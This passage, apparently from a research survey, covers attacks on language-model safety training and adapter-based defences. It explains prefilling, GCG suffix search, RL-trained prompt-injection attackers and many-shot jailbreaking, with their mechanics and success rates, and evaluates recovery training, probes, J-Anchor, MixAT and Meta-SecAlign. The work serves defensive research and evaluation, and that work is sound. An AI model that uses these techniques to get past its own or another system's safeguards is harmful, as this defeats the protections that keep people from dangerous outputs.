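Here x is the request, y_<k is the harmful answer up to position k, and the sum runs over every possible next token v. A value of zero means the two models make identical predictions. For both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

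They also prefilled the answers of base models, which have had no safety training, with a refusal. With the most effective refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

The probability of a harmful answer is roughly a product of two factors:

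P(harmful answer) = P(agreeable opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a model begins to comply with a harmful request in 1% of attempts and, once it has begun, continues 80% of the time. It then gives a harmful answer in 0.8% of attempts, or one in 125. If the attacker writes the compliant opening, every answer begins with compliance and the rate rises to 80%.

If an adapter makes agreeable openings a hundred times rarer but doesn't change the second factor, plain requests succeed 0.008% of the time, which looks excellent on a static test. Prefilling still succeeds 80% of the time, so the adapter adds no protection against this attack.

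Training on complete refusals pushes a model towards this outcome. For a refusal with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the training loss is

−Σ log P(r_t | x, r_<t)

Every term is conditioned on the answer so far being a refusal, and no term includes a harmful opening, so training does not act directly on the second factor. According to Qi and colleagues, reinforcement learning has a similar gap because it scores answers that the model writes itself. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalise.

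Using a LoRA instead of full fine-tuning changes which weight updates are possible, but not the loss. An adapter could still generalise to prefilled answers, since a weight update also affects inputs unlike its training data. However, the clearest success so far in defending against prefilling with a LoRA is Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers, which were trained directly on harmful text.

### How well prefilling works

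Struppek and colleagues' study is the broadest, covering 50 open-weight models and 179 requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They counted an attack as successful only if two judges both rated the answer harmful enough. On most of the large recent models they highlight, the best single strategy succeeded between 74% and more than 90% of the time. With all 23 strategies available, the success rate approached 100% for nearly every model. Even on the most resistant model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, attacks succeeded for 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

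Prefilling does not fully explain these figures. Without it, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the researchers made each request 115 times.

Results depend heavily on how many openings the attacker may try. If one opening works on half the requests and another works on the other half, trying both raises the success rate from 50% to 100%. The opening's wording also matters, and published results for 8-billion-parameter models vary widely. Kuo and colleagues found that one generic opening had little effect on such a model. In *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026), a short fixed opening raised the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 6% to 65% on 100 AdvBench requests.

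Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, tailored the opening to each request by restating it. They tested three versions, which differed only slightly in wording and layout, on 100 AdvBench requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version succeeded on 77% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 90%. On Qwen3-8B, a trivial change of layout raised the success rate from 61% to 98%. Gemma-7B was much more resistant, and at least one version succeeded on only 22% of requests. The model often began to comply, then stopped and refused.

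Each version worked several times as often as GCG, even though GCG had searched for a separate suffix for every request. But the GCG runs were weak, doing little better than plain requests on Llama and Gemma. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis acknowledge that their search stopped early, which may have weakened the attack. Other groups report success rates from 23.7% to 88% for GCG on Llama-2-7B. The difference in compute is more reliable. The whole prefilling experiment took about 7 GPU-hours, compared with 64 for GCG.

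A method called sockpuppetting combines the two attacks by optimising a string and placing it at the start of the answer instead of the end of the request. A single string, optimised on 25 requests, succeeded on 71 of 100 other requests on Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate on Gemma-7B was 31%, higher than that of the simple openings. Much of sockpuppetting's advantage over ordinary suffixes came from using a different target phrase. When both attacks used the same phrase, the advantage nearly vanished on Llama and Gemma.

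Sockpuppetting could still be important for testing adapters because the search, unlike a fixed list of openings, can adjust to the defended checkpoint. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested only models without a dedicated defence against prefilling. They recommend that anyone proposing such a defence test it with a range of openings, not just the usual one.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report that vLLM, a program for serving models, and several hosted providers offered prefilling in 2026. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues prefilled Claude Sonnet 4's answers through Anthropic's interface. The model's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens of harmful text. Providers can withdraw the feature or restrict it to certain models, so these reports may be out of date.

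### Recognising harm without refusing

Prefilling could work by preventing the model from detecting that a request is harmful, or by preventing it from refusing even when it does. Two studies from 2026 support the second explanation.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a linear classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using a model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request when asked plainly, but only 3% when its answer was prefilled with a short agreeable opening. The classifier's average score was 0.975 out of 1 for the requests that the model answered after prefilling, and 0.966 for those it refused when asked plainly. Across four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, the average for answered requests ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

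Part of this result follows from the architecture. Activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so text in the answer cannot change a reading taken at the end of the prompt. The experiment does show, however, that the models comply with requests they strongly represent as harmful.

Yang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce later, to track both signals through the attacker's opening. They measured how strongly the activations pointed towards words of refusal and words for harm, compared with activations on harmless prompts. Both signals weakened as the opening grew longer. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level of harmless prompts, while the harm signal remained above that level. As the model wrote its answer, the refusal signal recovered more strongly when the attack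 failed than when it succeeded.

Kwon also looked for where refusal fails, and found it easier to identify by position in the text than by layer. To test this, Kwon added a direction representing harmfulness to the activations at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B and counted how often the model refused again.

| Part of the answer that received the harm direction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | 41% |
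| First half, including the attacker's opening | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| One token at the start | 9% |

The first half covered the attacker's opening and about seven further tokens. In a similar test, random directions of the same size restored refusal 14% of the time, compared with 48% for the harm direction, so general disturbance explains some of the effect. Kwon had more success with the average difference between the model's activations when refusing and when complying. Adding it to the first half of new answers made the model refuse 74% of harmful requests, while a random vector of the same size had no effect.

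To test why the opening is so effective, Kwon blocked the early answer tokens from attending to the attacker's words, which raised refusals from 3% to 24%. When Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other text, the refusal rate was 1%. Blocking attention to the attacker's words also reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the base model, which has no refusal training. The opening therefore seems to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, and less by suppressing a safety mechanism.

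Most of this evidence comes from very small models, although prefilling also cut refusals from 100% to 15% in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. If the findings hold more widely, an adapter that only helps a model recognize harmful requests will do little against prefilling, because models already recognize them well. The adapter has to make the model more likely to refuse after it has begun a compliant answer, even though the model strongly tends to continue it.

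### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues addressed the gap in the training data directly. Their recovery examples contain a request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r. Training minimises

−log P(r | x, h_≤k)

Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless instructions to preserve its usual behaviour. They updated the model itself and do not describe an adapter.

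| Harmful tokens prefilled | ASR, original chat model | ASR after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training added 39 to 53 percentage points of protection. It also lowered GCG's success rate on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%. General helpfulness fell slightly, as the model's win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%. The loss does not require full fine-tuning, and DeepRefusal trains a LoRA partly on similar examples.

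Other training methods can also extend refusal beyond the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary direct preference optimisation with a version that presents the training data in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of a harmful answer, the staged version suppressed the harmful text 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models. According to the paper, this is why the staged version resists prefilling better.

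In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise their intended answer, check the summary against safety rules, and only then reply. They report that these models resisted prefilling better than both the original models and models with ordinary safety fine-tuning. However, an attacker who controls the start of the output may be able to skip the check. Struppek and colleagues attacked the reasoning model GPT-OSS by leaving its reasoning stage empty and prefilling the final answer. Their best strategy succeeded more than 90% of the time.

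The prefilled answers in Qi and colleagues' test were no longer than those in their training data. Zhang and colleagues tried much longer ones on a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2-9B. After 500 harmful tokens, five times the depth used in training, the model refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused. Recovery training was therefore much less effective at this length, but it still raised the refusal rate by at least 45 percentage points.

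An attacker needs a source for such long openings. Zhang and colleagues got theirs from a GPT model they had fine-tuned to give harmful answers. Anyone with such a model has less reason to attack another. But their examples with Claude Sonnet 4 needed only 100 to 200 tokens of generic text, which would be easy to write.

Recovery training also proved easy to undo by accident. Zhang and colleagues trained a rank-32 LoRA on ordinary instructions on top of the recovery-trained Gemma, and within 50 steps the model's refusal rate after a 100-token opening fell from 90% to 10%. An operator who adds a harmless task adapter to a defended checkpoint should therefore repeat the prefilling test on the combined model.

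### Checking the answer as the model writes it

Any-Depth Alignment (ADA), Zhang and colleagues' own defence, leaves the weights unchanged. It relies on the formatting tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, where a model normally decides whether to refuse. ADA inserts these tokens again partway through an answer, on a temporary copy of the conversation. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens, and the system stops the original answer if they contain a refusal. In the other version, a linear probe reads the activation h at an inserted token and computes

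P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀh + c)))

where training sets the weights w and the constant c. The probe was the more reliable version. On Gemma-2-9B it caught at least 99.7% of answers with 500 prefilled tokens, and it stayed close to 100% at 2,500 tokens on all the open models tested.

These results may overstate how well the probe works, because a misaligned GPT model supplied the harmful text for both the probe's training and the prefilling tests. But the probe also worked on text from other models. Against four jailbreaks that let Gemma-2-9B write its own answers, the probe reduced the average success rate on AdvBench from 76.5% to 2.0%.

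Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models with LoRAs to test whether the probe would still work. They kept the LoRA on while the model wrote its answer, but computed the activations at the inserted tokens both with and without it. With long prefilled openings, detection was almost identical either way, which suggests that the original weights supply most of the signal.

Switching the LoRA off during detection sometimes helped against other jailbreaks. One of these was AutoDAN, which automatically searches for readable jailbreak prompts. After 100 steps of harmless fine-tuning on Gemma-2-9B, it succeeded 34% of the time with the LoRA on during detection and 16% with it off. The LoRAs came from either ordinary instruction training or deliberately harmful training, so the experiment shows that a task adapter can interfere with detection, but it did not test whether a safety adapter would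 improve it.

Yang and colleagues' defence, J-Anchor, tries to restore the fading refusal signal. Before processing the attacker's opening, it records a refusal score and a harm score for the request, each measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. It then sets a target for each of several refusal directions:

target = ρ × max(refusal score, harm score)

where ρ is a constant. If the score at a later token falls short of the target, J-Anchor adds the missing amount along that direction. With scores of 2 and 1 and ρ = 3, the target is 6, so a token that scores 0.5 receives a correction of 5.5. A gate switches the whole process off for requests that look harmless at the start.

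The table compares J-Anchor with the two versions of ADA, and Yang and colleagues ran all three. The attack success rates are for StrongREJECT requests, and the last column gives refusals of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Model | Defence | ASR, short opening | ASR, 500-token opening | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% |
| | ADA, further writing | 1.0% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
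| | ADA, probe | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| | J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | None | 82.7% | 92.3% | 12.0% |
| | ADA, further writing | 0.0% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| | ADA, probe | 4.8% | 8.9% | 60.4% |
| | J-Anchor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 77.3% | 91.7% | 6.0% |
| | ADA, further writing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
| | ADA, probe | 0.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| | J-Anchor | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.4% |

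All three defences stop nearly all of these attacks. They differ mainly in how often they refuse harmless prompts. On two models, the probe refused them far more often than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where it wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest prompts on Gemma-2-9B. Those tests used a different model, and a rival group ran the probe in these ones, so it may have needed better tuning.

J-Anchor works, but it is less certain why. On Gemma-4, corrections along random directions also reduced the attack's success rate to 0.3%, so restoring refusal in particular was not necessary there. On Llama-3.1-8B, random corrections left the success rate at 49.5% for the short opening, which supports Yang and colleagues' account.

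The openings were chosen in advance and not adapted to the defence. An adaptive attacker could search for openings that work while J-Anchor is running, or reword the request so that the gate stays closed. An attacker who has the weights can remove J-Anchor and ADA, as they could an external filter, so both are useful mainly to providers that allow prefilling on models they host.

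## Optimised suffixes and searched prompts

An attacker who can't write the start of the model's answer can search for a prompt that makes the model begin by agreeing to the request. The resulting prompt is ordinary text, so it can work through any chat window. An adapter can look almost perfect or almost useless depending on how good the search is.

### Three ways to search

Let x be the request, s the suffix, and t an agreeable opening made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on. The attacker wants the s that maximises

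log P(t | x, s) = Σ log P(t_j | x, s, t_<j)

The suffix attack has the same objective as the embedding attack, but every part of s must be a real token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, far too many to try.

GCG uses the gradient to decide which changes are worth trying. Let g be the gradient of the loss −log P(t | x, s) with respect to the embedding e of one suffix token. Swapping in a token with embedding e′ changes the loss by roughly

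gᵀ(e′ − e)

If g = (2, −1), e = (1, 1) and e′ = (0, 2), the estimate is −3, so the swap looks promising. One backward pass gives g at every position, which is enough to estimate all two million single swaps. The estimates are rough because a swap is a large jump and the network isn't linear, so GCG samples a few hundred of the most promising swaps, runs the model on each, keeps the best and repeats the process.

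Random search needs no gradients. The attacker changes part of the suffix at random, reads the probability of the target opening from the interface, and keeps the change if the probability has risen. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used this method in 2024. It depends on seeing probabilities, because a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand is progress, but an attacker who sees only text would get a refusal both times.

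An attacker can also train a second language model to write the prompts. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, do this using only the target's answers. Their attacker model writes a group of prompts for the same goal, and each earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, gives each prompt the score

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

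and makes high-scoring prompts more likely. If one prompt in ten works, it scores 3 and each failure scores −1/3. If none works, every score is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Against a defence that blocks 99% of prompts, about 90% of groups of ten would contain no success.

Ordinary GRPO also tends to settle on the wording of the first few successes and stop exploring. Yin and colleagues add a bonus for varied prompts, which is largest while successes are rare, and give each rare success more weight. Their reward depends on the target's whole response, so a response that starts to comply and then refuses gets no reward. Once trained, the attacker model can write prompts for new cases without a new search.

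### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

Ablation removes the refusal direction by editing the model, but Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix can suppress the same direction using text alone. They tested Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions that it refused, running each one as written, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the instruction had no suffix or a random one. With the optimised suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless instructions.

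Arditi and colleagues traced part of the change to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They picked the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the instruction, which contains the harmful content. When the optimised suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix and they wrote much less along the refusal direction.

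An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among tokens. Suppose it gives 0.8 of its attention to the instruction and writes 5 units along the refusal direction for each unit of attention there, for a total of 4. If a suffix reduces the attention on the instruction from 0.8 to 0.2, the total falls to 1. An adapter that strengthened the head's output by half would raise the total under attack only to 1.5, while one that kept the head's attention on the instruction could restore it to 4.

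This evidence comes from one small model and one suffix. In 2023, Zou and others reported in work on representation engineering that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues contrast their own finding with this, but both can be true, since a model can represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

On HarmBench, GCG and ablation were about equally effective against Qwen models. GCG, with a separate suffix for each request, succeeded 79.5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 83.5% on the 14-billion one, compared with 79.2% and 84.3% for ablation. A single suffix used for every request still succeeded 73.3% of the time on the smaller model. These results show that an attacker who can only supply text may lose little, though they don't prove that the two attacks share a mechanism.

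### Suffixes after further training

Operators often add adapters for ordinary tasks to a model that already refuses harmful requests. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested how this affects the model's resistance to GCG. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, using a rank-16 LoRA for each domain. These are domain adapters designed to preserve safety, not safety adapters, so the results show how well existing refusals survive domain training.

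SafeAnchor looks for the directions in the adapter's parameters that matter most for safe answers, using 500 example prompts and responses. About eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the measured sensitivity. If the columns of V are those directions and g is the training gradient, the method replaces g with

g′ = g − V(Vᵀg)

Ablation uses the same projection to remove refusal from the activations, while SafeAnchor uses it to keep domain training from overwriting refusal. SafeAnchor relaxes the projection in layers that matter less for safety, and runs a short round of safety training if refusals still decline.

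The table compares it with four alternatives. Safe LoRA projects each finished adapter onto directions associated with safety. Safety interleaving mixes 10% safety examples into the training data, and SafeGrad removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety. The safety score is the average of refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias, measured without an attack.

| Training method | Safety score | Harmful requests refused under GCG |
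|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | Not reported |
| Standard LoRA | 43.6 | 31.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 44.7% |
| Safety interleaving | 64.8 | 49.3% |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 54.6% |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 78.4% |

With standard LoRA, the model refused less than a third of requests under attack, although nobody had trained it to be harmful. SafeAnchor preserved far more refusals and scored only 1.3 points lower on the domain tasks. But it's unclear how much resistance the model lost even with SafeAnchor, because there is no GCG result for the original model.

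Guo and colleagues point out that SafeAnchor leads SafeGrad by more under attack (23.8 points) than on the safety score (17.8), and infer that SafeAnchor adds robustness that ordinary tests miss. But the two gaps aren't comparable, because refusal makes up only a third of the safety score. The original model's average safety score of 91.4 is also surprisingly high. Even with perfect refusal and no bias, the model would need 74.2% on the truthfulness test to reach it. Arditi and colleagues measured 52.8% on that test for the much larger Llama-2 70B. A different way of scoring the test might explain the difference.

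Guo and colleagues ran a short GCG attack of 20 steps with 256 candidates per step, or 5,120 trials per request. A standard run, such as the one in *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), allows 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 trials, which is 50 times as many. GCG normally changes one token per step, so 20 steps are barely enough to replace a 20-token suffix once. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a full run would give lower refusal rates, but say that the short run preserves the ranking of the methods. Even if it does, a full run could shrink the gaps between them to almost nothing, so 78.4% is best read as an upper limit.

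According to *MIXAT* (2025), a full GCG run on 240 requests would take six days on one A100 GPU for each model tested, or 36 minutes per request.

### Adversarial training through adapters

MixAT, the method that *MIXAT* introduces, trains LoRA adapters on attacks generated during training. Generating suffixes is slow. Disturbing the input embeddings is much faster, but models trained this way remain vulnerable to reworded requests. MixAT combines disturbed embeddings with rewording. Its training inputs have the form

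x̂ = x′ + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x′ is either the plain request or a persuasive paraphrase and δ is the disturbance most likely to produce a harmful answer. The adapter then learns to minimise

log P(harmful answer | x̂) − log P(refusal | x̂) − log P(normal answer | normal request)

The table gives results for 40 HarmBench requests. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if GCG, any of five other attacks or the plain request succeeded. The last column shows how often the model answered the harmless requests in XSTest.

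| Model | Adapter trained on | ASR, GCG | ASR, any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | No adapter | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| | Embeddings only | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| | Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| | MixAT | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | No adapter | 47.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| | Embeddings only | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| | Paraphrases only | 52.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
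| | MixAT | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No adapter | 70.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| | Embeddings only | 12.5% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| | Paraphrases only | 80.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

MixAT adds 25 to 72.5 percentage points of protection against GCG. The embedding perturbations seem to provide most of it, since training on paraphrases alone helped on only one of the three models. This makes sense because an embedding attack is a suffix attack that isn't restricted to real tokens. Paraphrases matter for the other attacks, which usually beat the adapters trained on embeddings alone.

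The adapters also made the models answer far fewer harmless requests. With MixAT, Llama-3 answered only 40% of them, so some of its apparent robustness may be a general tendency to refuse sensitive subjects. Chance also affected the results, as three Zephyr adapters trained from different random seeds answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the same requests.

Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training data lowered GCG's success rate to 2.5% on both Zephyr and Llama-3, but made training take about eight times as long. Training on suffixes alone gives much narrower protection. R2D2, a version of Zephyr fine-tuned against GCG, resisted every GCG attack in this test, but at least one other attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests.

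An adaptive defender also does better than one who prepares attacks in advance. When the researchers generated all the training attacks against the original Llama-3, GCG's success rate against the finished adapter was 40.0% instead of 22.5%, and the rate at which at least one attack succeeded was 55% instead of 25%.

Suffixes optimised on three Zephyr models never worked on the Llama-3 adapter, but a search on that adapter succeeded 22.5% of the time. An evaluator who only reused the old suffixes would have reported that the adapter was perfectly secure. However, some suffixes do transfer between merged models.

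With 40 requests, each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the success rate, and a measured rate of 12.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 26%. Results also vary by chance between runs of the same attack. On a Zephyr model trained on embeddings alone, PAIR succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time in three runs. GCG varied less, with rates of 5.0%, 7.5% and 5.0%.

### Adapter scale, quantisation and temperature

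An operator can strengthen or weaken an adapter without retraining by multiplying its update by a number λ, as with any task vector. *MIXAT* tested values from 0 to 1.5 on Zephyr. As λ rose, attacks succeeded less often and the model's usefulness declined gradually. Values between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness, but above 1 the model began refusing too often.

Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to save memory. For a MixAT adapter trained without quantisation, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests at full precision and 15.0% after conversion to 4 bits. GCG succeeded on 5.0% in both cases. The drop from 22.5% to 15.0% is only three requests, so it is little evidence that quantisation improves safety, but there is also no sign that quantisation undoes the defence. These results don't show how much of a very small adapter would survive merging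 at low precision.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. The researchers sampled ten answers to each GCG attack prompt against the Llama-3 adapter at several temperatures. The average success rate hardly changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful rose with temperature.

This happens because higher temperatures spread the risk over more prompts. Suppose an attempt succeeds 20% of the time on average. If a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, ten attempts at each prompt succeed on only 20% of them. If every prompt works a fifth of the time, ten attempts succeed on 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An evaluator who samples one answer per prompt at temperature zero can't distinguish these cases.

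### Meta-SecAlign and prompt injection

The clearest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks on an adapter comes from prompt injection, a related problem in which the user is honest and an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The model should ignore those instructions and finish the user's task. Refusing the task also counts as a failure, so these results apply only indirectly to adapters that teach refusal.

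Chen and colleagues trained LoRAs of rank 64 for Llama-3.1-8B and rank 32 for Llama-3.3-70B. Each training example contains a user's task, some data with a planted instruction, a good answer y₊ that does the task, and a bad answer y₋ that follows the planted instruction. Direct preference optimisation minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

where π is the model with the adapter, π₀ is the original, β is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the adapter makes the good answer more likely, relative to the original model, and the bad one less likely.

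An adapter can satisfy this objective in a useless way. An earlier method, SecAlign, always planted the instruction at the end of the data, and models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. On AgentDojo, a test of models that use tools, SecAlign reduced the 70B model's attack success rate from 14.7% to 0%, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. Meta-SecAlign varies the position of the planted instruction and uses the original model's own answers as training examples. The resulting model completed 84.5% of the tasks, with an attack success rate of 1.9%.

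The defence can be adjusted through α, the constant that scales a LoRA. Chen and colleagues trained with α = 8, so the weights at any other setting are

W(α) = (1 − α/8)W + (α/8)W_defended

The model is undefended at α = 0, has half the update at α = 4, and has the full update at α = 8. On the 70B model, the average success rate of fixed attacks fell as α rose, while average performance on ordinary tasks barely changed. Half the update doesn't necessarily give half the protection, because the model's behaviour isn't linear in its weights.

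The ability to switch an adapter off is a much smaller weakness when the adapter defends against prompt injection than when it teaches refusal, because in prompt injection the operator wants the protection and the attacker controls only the planted text. An attacker can still download the public weights and search for an injection on their own computer.

Chen and colleagues ran this search with GCG on the 208 AlpacaFarm examples from one of their fixed tests, in which the planted instruction asks the model to print a particular word. On the 70B model, six fixed attacks together succeeded on 95.7% of examples without the adapter and 0.5% with it. GCG succeeded on 98.1% without the adapter and 47.1% with it. The adapter therefore lowered the success rate by about 95 points for the fixed attacks, but only 51 for GCG. On the 8B model, the adapter lowered GCG's success rate from 87.0% to 20.7%.

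Chen and colleagues consider GCG's access to the weights unrealistic and say their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks. GCG is not the strongest of these, so 20.7% may not be the 8B model's worst case.

### A learned attacker against the same adapter

Yin and colleagues attacked the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign without using its weights. They trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset, then tested it on 13 benchmarks, including some for document search and long texts. The table shows average success rates. TAP and Strategy are search methods similar to PAIR. RL-Hammer is an earlier learned attacker that trains against defended and undefended models together.

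| Attack | One attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 4–7% | – |
| TAP | 11% | – |
| PAIR | 16% | – |
| Strategy | 21% | – |
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

PISmith shows that nearly every example has a prompt that can defeat the adapter, although weaker searches make it look secure. Without a matching PISmith result for the original model, the adapter's exact benefit is unknown, but on these benchmarks it can add at most 13 points of protection against a single attempt and essentially none against ten.

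PISmith's success depends heavily on the details of its search. Without the bonus for variety, its success rate on a single attempt fell from 87% to 9%. Without the extra weight on rare successes, it fell to 57%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached only 5%, so an evaluator who tried nothing else might have concluded that the adapter could withstand learned attackers. Training on 300 examples from three datasets instead of 100 from one raised PISmith's rate to 99%.

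PISmith's hardest benchmark was a long-document task in which the model was instructed to give only the answer. PISmith still succeeded on 61% of single attempts, compared with 1% for RL-Hammer. Nasr and colleagues also found that Meta-SecAlign fails against a determined attacker, with their attack reaching a 96% success rate.

Less powerful searches gave an intermediate result. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, ran six adaptive attacks on several defences in AgentDojo. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that were strongest against fixed attacks, including Meta-SecAlign. Averaged over all the defences, the success rate of the most effective attack rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of this rise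 may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

Training a defence against a learned attacker can fail to protect against unfamiliar attacks, as He and colleagues found. They added attacks from RL-Hammer to a model's training data, but most of those attacks followed just two templates. The trained model resisted these, but the success rate of one unfamiliar attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Their own training method, RETA, rewards the attacker for finding new strategies and teaches the defended model to check each action against the user's task. It kept the success rates of all six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models.

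## Many-shot prompting

Many-shot prompting fills a long prompt with many example dialogues in which an assistant complies. It requires no search and no control over the model's answer. The examples make the model more likely to comply with the next request, without changing its weights. This ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt is called in-context learning, and it also has ordinary uses, such as translating the next word on a list of English words with their French translations.

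### The attack and its power law

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues attacked five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They had a model without safety training write hundreds of harmful questions and answers, shuffled these, formatted them as a conversation, and sent it as one prompt with the real request at the end. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. For requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the share of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached almost 70,000 tokens.

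The examples do not have to cover the subject of the request. For requests involving deception, examples drawn from all the other categories of harm worked as well as examples of deception, although examples only about discrimination failed. The examples also do not need the usual user and assistant labels. Replacing these with "Question" and "Answer" seemed, if anything, to strengthen the attack.

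Success rates say little while an attack nearly always fails, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability of particular harmful answers. If L(n) is the average of −log P(harmful answer) after n examples, their results fit

L(n) = Cn^(−α) + K

A lower L means a more effective attack. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is a floor. When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with its height set by C and its slope by α. Larger models tended to have a larger α and so needed fewer examples.

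Performance on harmless tasks such as trivia questions followed the same kind of law. If the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, as Anil and colleagues suspect, it may be hard to block the attack without damaging in-context learning.

### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised C and left α largely unchanged. They then trained on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless answer, and tested with up to 30 examples. C rose again and α barely moved. These results concern safety training in general, not adapters in particular.

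To see what this means for an attacker, take K = 0 and solve for the number of examples that brings the loss down to L:

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling C multiplies n by four. The table gives an example with C = 10 for the original model and C = 20 for the defended one. It uses e^(−L) as the probability of the harmful answer.

| Examples | Original: loss | Original: probability | Defended: loss | Defended: probability | Protection |
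|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 14% | 4 | 2% | 12 points |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 14% | 23 points |
| 400 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% | 24 points |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 78% | 0.5 | 61% | 17 points |
| 6,400 | 0.125 | 88% | 0.25 | 78% | 10 points |

The defended model needs four times as many examples as the original to reach each probability. The attack still works, and the defence helps less beyond a few hundred examples. An evaluator who stopped at 25 examples would see a success rate of 2% and might conclude that the model was safe.

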